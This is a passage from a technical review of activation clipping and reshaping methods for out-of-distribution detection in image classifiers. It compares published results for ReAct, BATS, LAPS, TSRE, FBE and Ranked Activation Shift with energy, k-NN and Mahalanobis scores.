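Their ResNet-50 classifies 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 75% for the one in the ReAct experiments, so it was trained differently. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) separated the effect of training from that of architecture by running 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. ReAct had its best or nearly its best result on the network with the original training, and its results were among those that declined most clearly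 as newer training methods raised classification accuracy. They tuned the detectors on held-out ID and OOD images, so a badly chosen threshold is a less likely explanation for the decline.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the activations. Training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of images, compress the features and leave fewer units active. If the high peaks that ReAct removes are no longer typical of OOD images, clipping mostly removes information. For networks trained this way, they recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, including k-NN.

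The effect of clipping also depends on the ID data. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested clipping with thresholds tuned on held-out OOD images. The table gives FPR95 for the energy score.

| ID data | Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.24 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.26 | 54.93 |
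| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 45.01 | 42.10 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50.46 | 42.46 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 72.29 | 49.01 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 93.29 | 64.06 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 88.48 | 66.15 |

Clipping made detection slightly worse on CIFAR-10, where the strongest activations of OOD images are weaker than those of ID images. Sun, Guo and Li had found a small improvement there, from 35.60% to 32.91%, so the effect on this dataset seems minor in either direction.

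The gains are largest where the plain energy score does worst. ConvNeXt-B improved by 29 points here, but a network with the same architecture improved by only 4 points in Müller and Hein's test (90.9% to 86.9%). The choice of threshold, the trained weights and the OOD sets could all contribute to the difference.

### A smaller spread instead of a wider gap

Guglielmo and Masana also ran an experiment relevant to the theory behind ReAct. They sorted the activations of each ID image from highest to lowest and averaged them across images at each rank. One version of their method lowers any activation of a test image that exceeds the ID average for its rank, and another raises any activation that falls below it.

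On the ImageNet ResNet-50, lowering high activations improved the energy score's average AUROC by 2.01 points. Raising low activations improved it by 2.17 points, and doing both improved it by 2.86.

The changes in the scores are more surprising, because Sun, Guo and Li's model implies that limiting high activations should lower OOD scores more than ID scores, and the opposite happened here.

| | Original activations | High activations lowered |
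|---|---|---|
| Mean ID score | 17.16 | 16.16 |
| Mean OOD score | 12.31 | 11.85 |
| Gap between the means | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Standard deviation, ID | 4.38 | 3.29 |
| Standard deviation, OOD | 2.48 | 1.96 |

The gap between the mean scores of ID and OOD images shrank by 11%, but ID scores varied 25% less and OOD scores 21% less, so the two groups overlapped less. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that the improvement comes more from the reduced spread than from any shift in the means.

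Their method limits each activation according to its rank, whereas ReAct uses a fixed threshold, so the result doesn't rule out Sun, Guo and Li's mechanism for ReAct. It does show that limiting high activations can help even when it lowers ID scores more than OOD scores.

### Clipping on both sides

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, had already built a method around reducing the spread. BATS keeps each channel (the unit's output before the network averages it over the image) within λ standard deviations of its mean:

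μ − λσ ≤ z ≤ μ + λσ.

BATS takes the mean and standard deviation from the constants that batch normalization already stores, so it needs no pass through the training data. Unlike ReAct, BATS gives each channel its own limits. The lower limit has an effect only if it is positive, because the ReLU that follows sets negative values to zero anyway.

If a channel's values are normally distributed, clipping them at λ = 1 cuts their variance by 48% and lowers the mean activation after ReLU by 0.083σ. At λ = 2 the variance falls by only 8% and the mean by 0.008σ. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. Tighter limits make the scores of unusual ID images less extreme, which helps because those images determine where the 95% threshold lies. Limits that are too tight distort the features until ID and OOD images have similar ones.

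On a ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 58.16% for the energy score, 32.22% with ReAct and 27.11% with BATS. Most of BATS's advantage over ReAct comes from the Textures dataset, where it lowers FPR95 from 51.31% to 38.90%.

*VRA* (2023) uses optimization to find the change to the activations that would best separate ID from OOD images. The solution suppresses abnormally low and high activations and amplifies those in between. The method approximates this with a simple piecewise function. The amplification is consistent with Guglielmo and Masana's finding that raising activations can help.

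Rakotoarivony (2025), in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used VRA as one part of a detector that multiplies several scores. The detector reached an average FPR95 of 27.57% on ImageNet with a large ResNet, 6 points better than the best single method in the comparison. VRA's share of that improvement is unclear because the detector also includes another method of reshaping activations.

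### Separate limits for each channel

Two later methods adjust the width of each channel's interval. LAPS starts from the BATS interval and compares the channel's mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ with the averages over all channels, μ̄ and σ̄. Its upper limit is μᵢ + λᵢσᵢ, with

λᵢ = λ + m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ),

where m and n are adjustable constants. The lower limit uses the same formula with the sign of the m term reversed. If m is positive, a channel with a low mean gets more room above the mean and less below it.

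*TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this with three more properties of the channel: how well it distinguishes the ID classes, how active it is on average, and how skewed its class averages are. The first two change the width of the interval. The skewness moves the whole interval, so a channel with a long right tail has lower values for both limits, and clipping removes more of the tail. TSRE subtracts the skewness directly from the limits, which is odd because skewness has no units, whereas the limits are on the scale of the activations. The same correction would therefore be much stronger in a network whose activations are small.

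Gao and colleagues used the energy score to compare all of these methods except VRA. The table gives FPR95 on ResNet-50 for each OOD set, and its last column gives the average for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | MobileNet-V2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 | 62.39 |
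| ReAct | 19.99 | 29.60 | 39.70 | 41.42 | 32.68 | 50.18 |
| BATS | 24.98 | 25.68 | 37.34 | 32.62 | 30.16 | 53.11 |
| LAPS | 12.72 | 15.81 | 24.71 | 41.49 | 23.68 | 34.99 |
| TSRE | 11.19 | 14.36 | 23.52 | 34.34 | 20.85 | 27.60 |

ReAct's result on ResNet-50 is close to the original one. BATS's lead over ReAct on ResNet-50 is half as large as in Zhu and colleagues' own test, and on MobileNet-V2 BATS does worse than ReAct, although their test had found it 5.6 points better. Two-sided clipping by itself may therefore add little.

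Adjusting the limits to each channel seems to matter more. LAPS improves on BATS by 6.5 points on ResNet-50 and by 18.1 on MobileNet-V2. Removing the skewness correction from TSRE raises its FPR95 on MobileNet-V2 from 27.60% to 32.35%, which suggests that the long tails Sun, Guo and Li noticed are worth treating separately. However, these methods have more settings to tune than ReAct, which has a single threshold, and Gao and colleagues find that results get worse when they move TSRE's settings away from the chosen values. ReAct also already works well on ResNet-50. This comparison does not test whether per-channel limits would make clipping work on the newer ResNets, where it fails almost completely.

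All of these results concern scores that use the classifier's outputs. Rakotoarivony tested several ways of reshaping activations with eight scores on ImageNet, and only the Mahalanobis distance did not benefit. The proposed reason is that a distance depends on the exact position of the feature vector, which clipping changes.

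## What clipping does to nearest-neighbor distances

Normalized k-NN compares only the directions of feature vectors, so reshaping the activations can affect it only by changing those directions. Some methods that improve the energy score don't change them at all, so they have no effect on normalized k-NN.

### Scaling has no effect, but clipping does

SCALE, a method for classifier-based scores, multiplies each image's feature vector by a factor computed from that image's activations. According to Hassan (2026), the factor is exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all the activations and s₂ is the sum of those above a chosen percentile. For example, if the feature vector is h = (4, 1, 1, 1) and only the 4 is above the percentile, then s₁ = 7 and s₂ = 4. The factor is exp(1.75) ≈ 5.75, and the new vector is approximately (23.0, 5.75, 5.75, 5.75).

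This changes the logits and therefore the energy score. But for any positive number a,

ah/‖ah‖ = ah/(a‖h‖) = h/‖h‖,

so the normalized vector is the same as before. However much SCALE helps the energy score, it has no effect at all on normalized k-NN.

Clipping lowers only the activations above the threshold c, which usually changes the feature vector's direction. The direction stays the same only if no activation exceeds c or if all the nonzero activations are equal.

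Clipping at c = 1 turns the vector (4, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 1), which is 37° away from the original. Before clipping, the first unit accounts for 16/19 of the squared length, or 84%, and normalization gives (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23). After clipping, every normalized entry is 0.5. A single high activation distorts the whole normalized vector because dividing by the length shrinks the other entries too.

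The effect can also be large in a vector with thousands of entries. Suppose 205 of ResNet-50's 2,048 units have an activation of 2 and the rest have 0.3. Clipping at 1 rotates this vector by about 18°.

### The same clipping can lower or raise a distance

The table gives the normalized distances from the test vector (4, 1, 1, 1) to two bank vectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 0), with c = 1 and clipping done before normalization.

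| Vectors clipped | Distance to (1, 1, 1, 1) | Distance to (3, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Test and bank | 0 | 0.77 |
| Test only | 0 | 0.86 |
| Bank only | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Clipping both vectors lowers the first distance from 0.63 to 0, because the two vectors differed only in the peak. It raises the second distance from 0.34 to 0.77, because the peak was most of what those two vectors had in common. The nearest neighbor also changes from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1, 1).

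Clipping two vectors at the same threshold never increases the raw distance between them, because the difference between min(a, c) and min(b, c) is never larger than the difference between a and b. For example, clipping at 1 reduces the raw distance between (4, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 0) from 1.73 to 1.41. The normalized distance can still rise because clipping also shortens the vectors, here from 4.36 to 2 and from 3.16 to 1.41, and dividing by these smaller lengths magnifies the remaining differences.

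Reducing an activation can move a normalized vector toward its neighbors or away from them, so ReAct's argument about logits gives no guarantee for normalized distances. Clipping helps k-NN if it removes peaks that separate ID images from their neighbors, or peaks that an OOD image shares with the bank. It hurts if it removes peaks that make ID images of the same class similar.

With a very low threshold, every active unit ends up at c and every inactive unit stays at 0. The cosine between two vectors then depends only on which units are active, so k-NN ignores how strongly they respond. The cosine equals the number of units active in both vectors, divided by the square root of the product of the number active in each. In the example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0) share two active units, so the cosine is 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71.

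### Clipping before or after normalization

Clipping before normalization is different from clipping after it. After normalization no entry can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 has no effect. If all 2,048 entries of a normalized vector were equal, each would be 0.022, which roughly indicates how low a useful threshold would have to be.

Clipping a normalized vector at c′ has the same effect on its direction as clipping the original vector at c′‖h‖. The effective threshold is therefore proportional to the vector's length, so two vectors with the same direction still have the same direction after clipping. But clipping shortens the normalized vectors by different amounts, so the detector has to normalize them again to keep differences in length out of the distance.

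Clipping at a fixed threshold before normalization affects long and short vectors differently. The vectors (4, 1, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) point the same way, so the distance between them after normalization is 0. Clipping both at 1 changes the first to (1, 1, 1, 1) and leaves the second unchanged, which raises the normalized distance to 0.63. Clipping first can therefore make the distance depend partly on vector length, which normalization is meant to remove.

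Clipping could be useful on a SupCon network, where ID vectors tend to be longer than OOD vectors. The threshold would cut the peaks of long ID vectors in both the test set and the bank. Short OOD vectors would keep more of their peaks and end up farther from the bank. No one seems to have tested whether this happens.

### Three measurements that disagree

Sun and colleagues found that clipping greatly improved k-NN on their SupCon ResNet-50, but two later papers found almost no change. Park, Jung and Teoh's NNGuide paper and *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both combined ReAct with k-NN and several other scores. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

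| Source | FPR95, k-NN | FPR95 with clipping | AUROC, k-NN | AUROC with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 38.47 | 26.45 | 90.91 | 93.76 |
| Liu and colleagues | 39.45 | 39.11 | 90.66 | 90.69 |
| Park, Jung and Teoh | 43.22 | 42.42 | 89.63 | 89.46 |

The values for Liu and colleagues' k-NN without clipping are calculated from their results on the individual sets. Their published average, 38.88%, also includes a fifth set, OpenImage-O. Comparing it with 39.11% would wrongly suggest that clipping made k-NN worse on the four sets.

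All three papers probably used the same network, or nearly the same one, so a difference in networks probably does not explain the disagreement. Park, Jung and Teoh used the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues released with their code. Its classification accuracy was 78.73% in their test and 79.10% in the original paper. Liu and colleagues do not say how their ResNet-50 was trained, but their k-NN results without clipping are within about two points of Sun and colleagues' SupCon results on each of the four sets. Liu and colleagues' energy results are also nearly identical to Park, Jung and Teoh's.

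The size of the feature bank is not an obvious explanation either. Park, Jung and Teoh used only 1% of the training images, but Sun and colleagues found that using 1% made little difference without clipping. It could matter more with clipped features, which they did not test.

None of the three papers states the clipping threshold for k-NN, whether clipping comes before or after normalization, or whether it applies to the bank as well as the test images. Sun repeats the result in the later thesis without these details. The README for the original code, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, describes the trained networks and demonstration scripts but gives no setting for ReAct.

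The standard ReAct implementation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react* clips features at a default threshold of 1.0, passes them through the final layer, and calculates a score from the output. A k-NN detector needs the features themselves, so the programmer has to decide how to treat the bank of stored features, which this code does not cover.

Each of these choices could have a large effect:

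- **Threshold.** The value c = 1.00 came from a network trained with cross-entropy. The SupCon loss ignores the length of the features, so typical activations on a SupCon network could be much larger or smaller, and the same c would then clip a very different share of them.
- **Order.** Only clipping before normalization lets the length of a vector affect how far it turns.
- **Bank.** If the detector clips only the test vectors, an ID image can move away from a bank image with exactly the same features. With (4, 1, 1, 1) for both, the distance rises from 0 to 0.63.

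A poorly matched threshold seems the most likely of the three explanations, though this is a guess. On Park, Jung and Teoh's network, clipping lowered the energy score's FPR95 by only 6.9 points, compared with 27.0 in the original ReAct experiment. It also made the highest class probability a worse outlier score, whereas it had improved that score in the original experiment. Neither score uses a feature bank or normalization, so those can't explain the difference. But the features of a SupCon network may have fewer harmful peaks, in which case no threshold would give a large gain.

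The two later results are probably not independent. The papers' averages agree to within about a point on every other score they both tested, with and without clipping. Liu and colleagues may have used the same code and clipping settings as Park, Jung and Teoh, and so repeated any mistakes.

### A small average change hides large ones

Clipping changed k-NN's results on individual sets in Park, Jung and Teoh's experiment. The table gives FPR95 before and after clipping. The ViM score combines the logits with a feature vector's distance from the subspace where ID features mostly lie.

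| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 37.5 → 37.1 | 54.6 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 68.0 | 17.5 → 8.9 | 40.8 → 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 35.0 → 45.0 | 65.0 → 62.5 | 70.3 → 73.0 | 15.0 → 11.1 | 37.5 → 56.0 |
| Energy | 21.0 → 20.0 | 47.1 → 29.7 | 51.2 → 39.7 | 39.3 → 41.4 | 41.6 → 41.5 |
| ViM | 16.7 → 18.9 | 39.3 → 32.4 | 49.2 → 45.5 | 15.9 → 7.6 | 28.2 → 38.7 |
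| NNGuide | 12.0 → 11.1 | 31.6 → 20.5 | 38.9 → 30.0 | 24.9 → 17.3 | 31.6 → 35.1 |

Clipping halved k-NN's error on Textures but raised it by 12 points on OpenImage-O, a varied collection of natural photographs. Across all five test sets, clipping raised k-NN's average FPR95 from 42.73% to 44.54%. Without OpenImage-O, it lowered the average.

Sun and colleagues' result can't come from the same pattern. Their average FPR95 fell by 12.02 points, or 48.1 points in total over four sets. The FPR95 on Textures was only 15.55% to begin with, so at least 32.5 of those points must come from the other three sets, or about 11 points each on average. In Park, Jung and Teoh's experiment, results on those three sets got worse overall, so the two experiments differ in which sets improved as well as in the size of the gain.

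### Do the gains depend on the logits?

If clipping works by correcting inflated logits, it should improve scores that use logits and have little effect on the others. The next table compares average FPR95 on the usual four sets. SSD is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that measures the distance to a single mean instead of one mean per class. The averages without clipping for Liu and colleagues are again calculated from the individual sets.

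| Score | Uses logits | Liu and colleagues | Park, Jung and Teoh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | yes | not retested with ReAct | 39.62 → 32.69 |
| Highest logit | yes | 42.27 → 40.13 | 42.25 → 39.97 |
| Highest class probability | yes | 50.06 → 56.08 | 50.06 → 55.72 |
| NNGuide | partly | 26.57 → 18.85 | 26.86 → 19.72 |
| ViM | partly | 31.34 → 25.27 | 30.28 → 26.06 |
| k-NN | no | 39.45 → 39.11 | 43.22 → 42.42 |
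| Mahalanobis | no | not tested | 46.34 → 47.90 |
| SSD | no | 42.32 → 55.68 | 41.68 → 56.17 |

The averages mostly fit this prediction. Four of the five scores that use logits improved, and none of the three pure distances improved by even one point. SSD got worse by more than 13 points in both papers.

Unlike the other scores that use logits, the highest class probability got worse with clipping. Clipping shortens the feature vectors, which tends to narrow the gaps between logits and make the probabilities more even, including for ID images.

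On SUN and Places, clipping improved the energy score by 17 and 11 points but made k-NN worse. On Textures, it improved k-NN by 8.5 points and made the energy score slightly worse. NNGuide improved on all three sets. Its gains on SUN and Places probably come mainly from its energy score, and its gain on Textures from its similarity to the bank. ViM shows the same mixture. Both NNGuide and ViM got worse on OpenImage-O, as k-NN did.

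Clipping makes distances more useful for at least one kind of image, the close-up patterns in Textures, and this improvement cannot come from the logits. On the other sets, clipping may remove activation peaks that are needed to tell familiar objects from unfamiliar ones by distance.

The large losses for SSD may also have occurred because the mean and covariance came from unclipped training features. Clipping the test features would then have moved them away from the distribution described by those statistics. Neither paper reports whether the statistics were recalculated after clipping. Rakotoarivony's result for the Mahalanobis distance suggests that the problem is not limited to these two experiments.

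*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids the conflict by splitting the activations into two parts. It reshapes the "decisive" part, which contributes most to the classifier's output, and uses cosine similarity for the "insignificant" part, which contributes least. In the paper's comparison on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the cosine score alone had the best average of the distance-based methods and did particularly well on Textures. This result fits the idea that logits and distances benefit from different treatment, but the comparison doesn't test how clipping affects ordinary k-NN.

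### Clipping only the feature bank

Liu and colleagues propose Feature Bank Enhancement (FBE), a clipping method designed for distances. It changes the stored training features but not the test images. FBE is motivated by training features that are far from the center of the data. In one example feature channel, these extreme features were on average closer to iNaturalist images than to ID images.

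The method treats each dimension j of the feature vectors separately:

1. Calculate the mean μⱼ over all the vectors in the bank.
2. Calculate how far each training vector is from that mean, |zᵢⱼ − μⱼ|.
3. Find the λ-th percentile of these deviations and call it dⱼ*.
4. Replace every value above μⱼ + dⱼ* by μⱼ + dⱼ*, and every value below μⱼ − dⱼ* by μⱼ − dⱼ*.
5. Score test images against the new bank with k-NN or another distance-based method.

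Suppose a unit has a mean of 0.5 and dⱼ* = 0.8. The allowed range is −0.3 to 1.3, so clipping reduces a training activation of 3 to 1.3. The lower limit has no effect here because activations can't be negative. It affects only units whose dⱼ* is smaller than the mean.

Clipping the training value from 3 to 1.3 moves it closer to every test activation below the midpoint, 2.15, and farther from every one above it. A test image with an ordinary activation of 0.6 was 2.4 away on this unit and is now 0.7 away, but one with an activation of 2.8 was 0.2 away and is now 1.5 away. The method should therefore help if ID test images usually have ordinary activations and OOD images have more extreme ones. However, an ID image with a high activation also loses its close match in the bank.

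Liu and colleagues do not explain how they combine clipping with k-NN's normalization. If they clip vectors of length one and do not normalize them again, the vectors in the bank would no longer all have length one. The distances would then depend partly on how much length each bank vector had lost.

### How much Feature Bank Enhancement helps

FBE lowered k-NN's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.40% to about 24.75%. On Textures, where distance-based methods already did well, their results stayed about the same or improved slightly with FBE. Of the four methods Liu and colleagues tested with FBE, k-NN gained the most on average and SSD gained much less than the others. They suggest that the clipping limits may not fit SSD's assumptions about the shape of the data.

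The detailed results are for FBE combined with NNGuide. The table gives FPR95 on ImageNet.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide | 12.19 | 31.20 | 38.15 | 24.73 | 33.11 | 27.88 |
| NNGuide with FBE | 8.72 | 29.64 | 37.78 | 20.43 | 29.88 | 25.29 |

Results improved on all five sets, including OpenImage-O, where ReAct had made NNGuide perform worse in Park, Jung and Teoh's test. On CIFAR-10, FBE lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 from 9.63% to 8.72%. The extra computation is small. For k-NN, total processing time on ImageNet rose from 258 to 263 seconds.

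The effects of FBE and ReAct partly overlap. On the four usual sets, FBE lowers NNGuide's average by 2.4 points without ReAct, but only by 1.0 point with it (from 18.85% to 17.89%). Unlike ReAct, FBE clips only the bank, uses separate limits for each dimension, and clips on both sides of the mean. The experiments do not show which of these differences accounts for FBE's gains.

### What the simulation leaves out

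To explain FBE, Liu and colleagues simulate training and ID test features as normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. They give OOD features a larger standard deviation and a skewed distribution like the one in ReAct's theory. They clip the training features at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, which affects 5% of them, and then estimate how often an ID vector is closer to a training vector than an OOD vector is. Clipping raises this probability for every combination of spread and skewness they try.

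A short calculation shows why. For one dimension, the average squared distance between a training value t and an independent test value x is

Var(t) + Var(x) + (mean of t − mean of x)².

Clipping on both sides lowers Var(t) by about 9% and leaves the mean of t unchanged. The average squared distance therefore falls by the same amount for ID and OOD images, so the gap between the two averages stays the same. The ranking improves because the training vectors add less random variation to the distances. Guglielmo and Masana found a similar reduction in spread for the energy score.

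The same calculation also leads to a prediction that conflicts with real data. Tighter clipping reduces Var(t) further, so with many dimensions the simulated detector should work best when every training vector has shrunk to the mean. On real data, Liu and colleagues found that k-NN improved as they loosened very tight limits, and got worse only when the limits were so loose that hardly any features were clipped.

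The model does not capture this because it has a single cluster of training features, with no classes. In a real bank, much of the variation is between classes, and k-NN depends on those differences to find relevant neighbors. The simulation also uses a random training vector instead of the k-th nearest one and does not normalize the features. It supports the idea that extreme training values add noise, but it can't show how much clipping is best or how clipping interacts with normalization.

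Liu and colleagues present FBE mainly as a remedy for near-OOD images, with iNaturalist as their example. But in their results, iNaturalist was easier for k-NN than SUN, Places or OpenImage-O. They did not test FBE on harder near-OOD sets such as NINCO and SSB-hard.

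## Separating the effect of direction from the effect of outlying activations

Measuring how much normalization and clipping each contribute to k-NN requires testing all four combinations on the same network. Sun and colleagues report enough to determine the results of three of them on their SupCon ResNet-50. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. The value without normalization or clipping is calculated from the 61.05-point gain they report.

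| | Not clipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Not normalized | about 99.5 | not reported |
| Normalized | 38.47 | 26.45 |

No one seems to have published the fourth result, clipping without normalization. Park, Jung and Teoh's k-NN test doesn't include it because their score is a cosine similarity, which normalizes the features.

Park, Jung and Teoh also combined clipping with the Mahalanobis distance. This distance works with or without normalized features, but they probably normalized them here too. On a SupCon ResNet-50 with the same classification accuracy as theirs, Müller and Hein's raw Mahalanobis detector had an average FPR95 of 95.5% over five OOD sets, so its average on the three sets that both papers used was at least 92.5%. Park, Jung and Teoh's detector averaged 29% on those three, which is hard to explain if its features were raw.

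### Why the gains are not shares

Normalization adds 61 points, and clipping the normalized features adds another 12. Clipping might do much more, or nothing at all, on raw features, so these gains don't establish that normalization accounts for 84% of the 73-point improvement and clipping for 16%.

Clipping could do more than limit outlying activations, because it also evens out vector lengths. With a threshold of 1, no clipped vector with 2,048 non-negative entries can be longer than √2048, or about 45, whatever its original length. Clipping may therefore correct some of the same errors as normalization.

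The next table uses invented numbers. The bank vector is (4, 4, 0, 0), the ID test vector is (8, 6, 1, 0), and the outlier is (2, 1, 2, 1). Clipping at c = 2 applies to all three vectors.

| Processing | Length, ID | Length, outlier | Distance, ID | Distance, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.05 | 3.16 | 4.58 | 4.24 |
| Clipping only | 3.00 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| Normalization only | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
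| Clipping, then normalization | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Without processing, the outlier is closer to the bank than the ID vector is. Normalization or clipping alone corrects the order, so whichever is applied first seems to account for the whole improvement and the other seems to have no effect.

The same ambiguity affects error rates. The table below uses three invented values for the missing FPR95 to show how many points each step would gain if clipping came first.

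| Invented FPR95 with clipping only | Gain from clipping | Further gain from normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0 | 4.5 | 68.5 |
| 87.5 | 12.0 | 61.0 |
| 50.0 | 49.5 | 23.5 |

All three rows are compatible with the published results. In the last row, clipping accounts for two-thirds of the gain if it is added first and one-sixth if it is added second. Clipping's share is the same in either order only if the missing value is about 87.5%.

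Even with a fixed order, each step's share of the error reduction depends on the scale. Normalization accounts for 84% of the reduction in percentage points, 72% in the logarithm of the error rate, and 91% in its log-odds. The 12-point gain from clipping is uncertain, since two later papers found a gain of less than one point. With their results, clipping's share would be close to zero on any of these scales.

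The missing value would also depend on the threshold. With a very low threshold, the length of a clipped vector depends only on how many units are active. In Park, Chai and colleagues' tests, ID images had fewer active units than outliers, so their clipped vectors would be shorter, whereas ID vectors are usually longer on a SupCon network.

### Varying length and direction separately

Filling in the fourth cell would not separate the effects of a vector's direction and length, because clipping changes both. A finer experiment would vary them separately, taking each vector's direction from before or after clipping and scaling the vector to its original length, its clipped length, or a length of one. The published results fit into this design as follows.

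| Length | Original direction | Direction after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 99.5 | not tested |
| After clipping | not tested | clipping only, not reported |
| One | 38.47 | 26.45 |

The left column would show how much of the 61-point gain is possible just by shortening long vectors. The top row would show whether removing peaks helps when the lengths stay as they are. All six versions use the same stored features, so the images need to pass through the network only once. The clipping threshold and k should be chosen separately for each version, because a k that suits normalized features may not suit raw ones.

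In the bottom row, both versions have length one. If Sun and colleagues normalized after clipping, their 12-point gain must therefore come from the change in direction caused by clipping outlying activations. Direction and outlying activations are then compatible explanations for that gain.

### Replacing every activation with a typical value

Unlike either step alone, Ranked Activation Shift, the full version of Guglielmo and Masana's method, removes differences both in length and in how strongly a vector is concentrated in a few units. The first two steps use ID training images and happen once, in advance.

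1. Sort each training image's activations from highest to lowest.
2. Average the sorted lists across images, rank by rank. This gives a reference profile μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₘ, where μ₁ is the average of the highest activations, μ₂ the average of the second-highest, and so on.
3. Sort the test image's activations in the same way, keeping track of which unit has which rank.
4. Replace the activation of the unit at rank j by μⱼ, and leave the units in their original positions.

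For example, if two training images have activations (1, 5, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 2, 1), the sorted activations are (5, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0), so the profile is (4, 2, 1, 0). The table applies this profile to two invented test vectors.

| | Peaked vector | Weak vector |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 9, 0, 2) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| After | (1, 4, 0, 2) | (1, 4, 0, 2) |
| Length before | 9.27 | 0.71 |
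| Length after | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Strongest unit's share of squared length, before | 94% | 49% |
| Strongest unit's share of squared length, after | 76% | 76% |

In both vectors, the second unit is the strongest, followed by the fourth, the first and the third, so the two results are identical. L2 normalization would have made the vectors equally long but left one much more peaked than the other. Clipping at 4 would have lowered the 9 to 4 and left the weak vector unchanged.

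After the shift, images differ only in the order of their units. Surprisingly, this order is almost enough for classification. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.17% to 76.04%, and a vision transformer's stayed at 81.14%.

A k-NN detector on shifted features would therefore compare rankings. If the profile fell in equal steps, an image's nearest neighbors would be the training images with the highest Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. Normalizing the shifted vectors would change nothing, because they all have the same length. However, many units can be tied at zero after ReLU, and the shift then gives them slightly different values depending on how the sorting procedure breaks ties.

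### What the shift adds to normalization

Guglielmo and Masana compared the shift with L2 normalization for both the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distances. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. The ConvNeXt-B network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image dataset.

| Score | Features | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, SwinV2-S |
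|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | raw | 69.5 | 79.5 | 49.5 | 33.6 | 52.4 |
| Mahalanobis | normalized | 46.2 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | shifted | 41.0 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 22.1 | 37.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | raw | 52.5 | 76.1 | 62.5 | 31.7 | 48.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | normalized | 54.1 | 77.5 | 70.4 | 29.5 | 39.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | shifted | 47.1 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 23.3 | 38.8 |

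The shift has the lowest error in every column for both scores. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, normalization lowers the average over the five networks from 56.9% to 46.9%, and the shift lowers it to 39.9%. Two-thirds of the shift's improvement over normalization comes from CIFAR-100. On the other four networks, the shift beats normalization by only 1.3 to 5.2 points.

For the relative distance, normalization hardly changes the average (54.3% before, 54.2% after), while the shift lowers it to 42.2%. Both methods give the vectors equal lengths, so equal lengths alone can't explain the difference. The pattern of magnitudes within each vector must also matter.

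On the ResNet-50, normalization hurts both scores. The shift also discards length, yet the shifted features do slightly better than the raw ones with the ordinary distance and much better with the relative distance. Either losing length is not the main reason normalization hurts, or the shift more than makes up for that loss by evening out the activations.

The comparison may mix two definitions of FPR95. The raw and normalized results on the four networks other than the CIFAR-10 one match Müller and Hein's to the decimal, so Guglielmo and Masana may have copied them. If they calculated only the shifted results with the OpenOOD code from their main experiments, which defines FPR95 differently, the change in definition could explain part of the difference. An AUROC comparison would settle this.

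Whatever its exact size, the gain can't be attributed to removing outliers, because the shift lowers high activations but also raises low ones and erases all other differences in magnitude between images whose units rank in the same order. The Mahalanobis results don't separate these effects.

They also do not show what the shift would do for k-NN, which Guglielmo and Masana include only as a baseline. The shift may help the Mahalanobis distance by making the features fit the shared covariance matrix better, which would not help k-NN. Normalized k-NN had an FPR95 of 76.6% on the CIFAR-100 network in Müller and Hein's test, so that network would be a good place to try combining it with the shift.

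On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the shift raised the FPR95 of ViM, whose score is partly a distance, from 43.04% to 45.13% and lowered its AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47%. On the three smaller ID datasets, ViM's AUROC rose slightly. The ImageNet result is a reason for caution, because differences in magnitude that only add noise to one score may be useful to another.

### Lowering high activations and raising low ones

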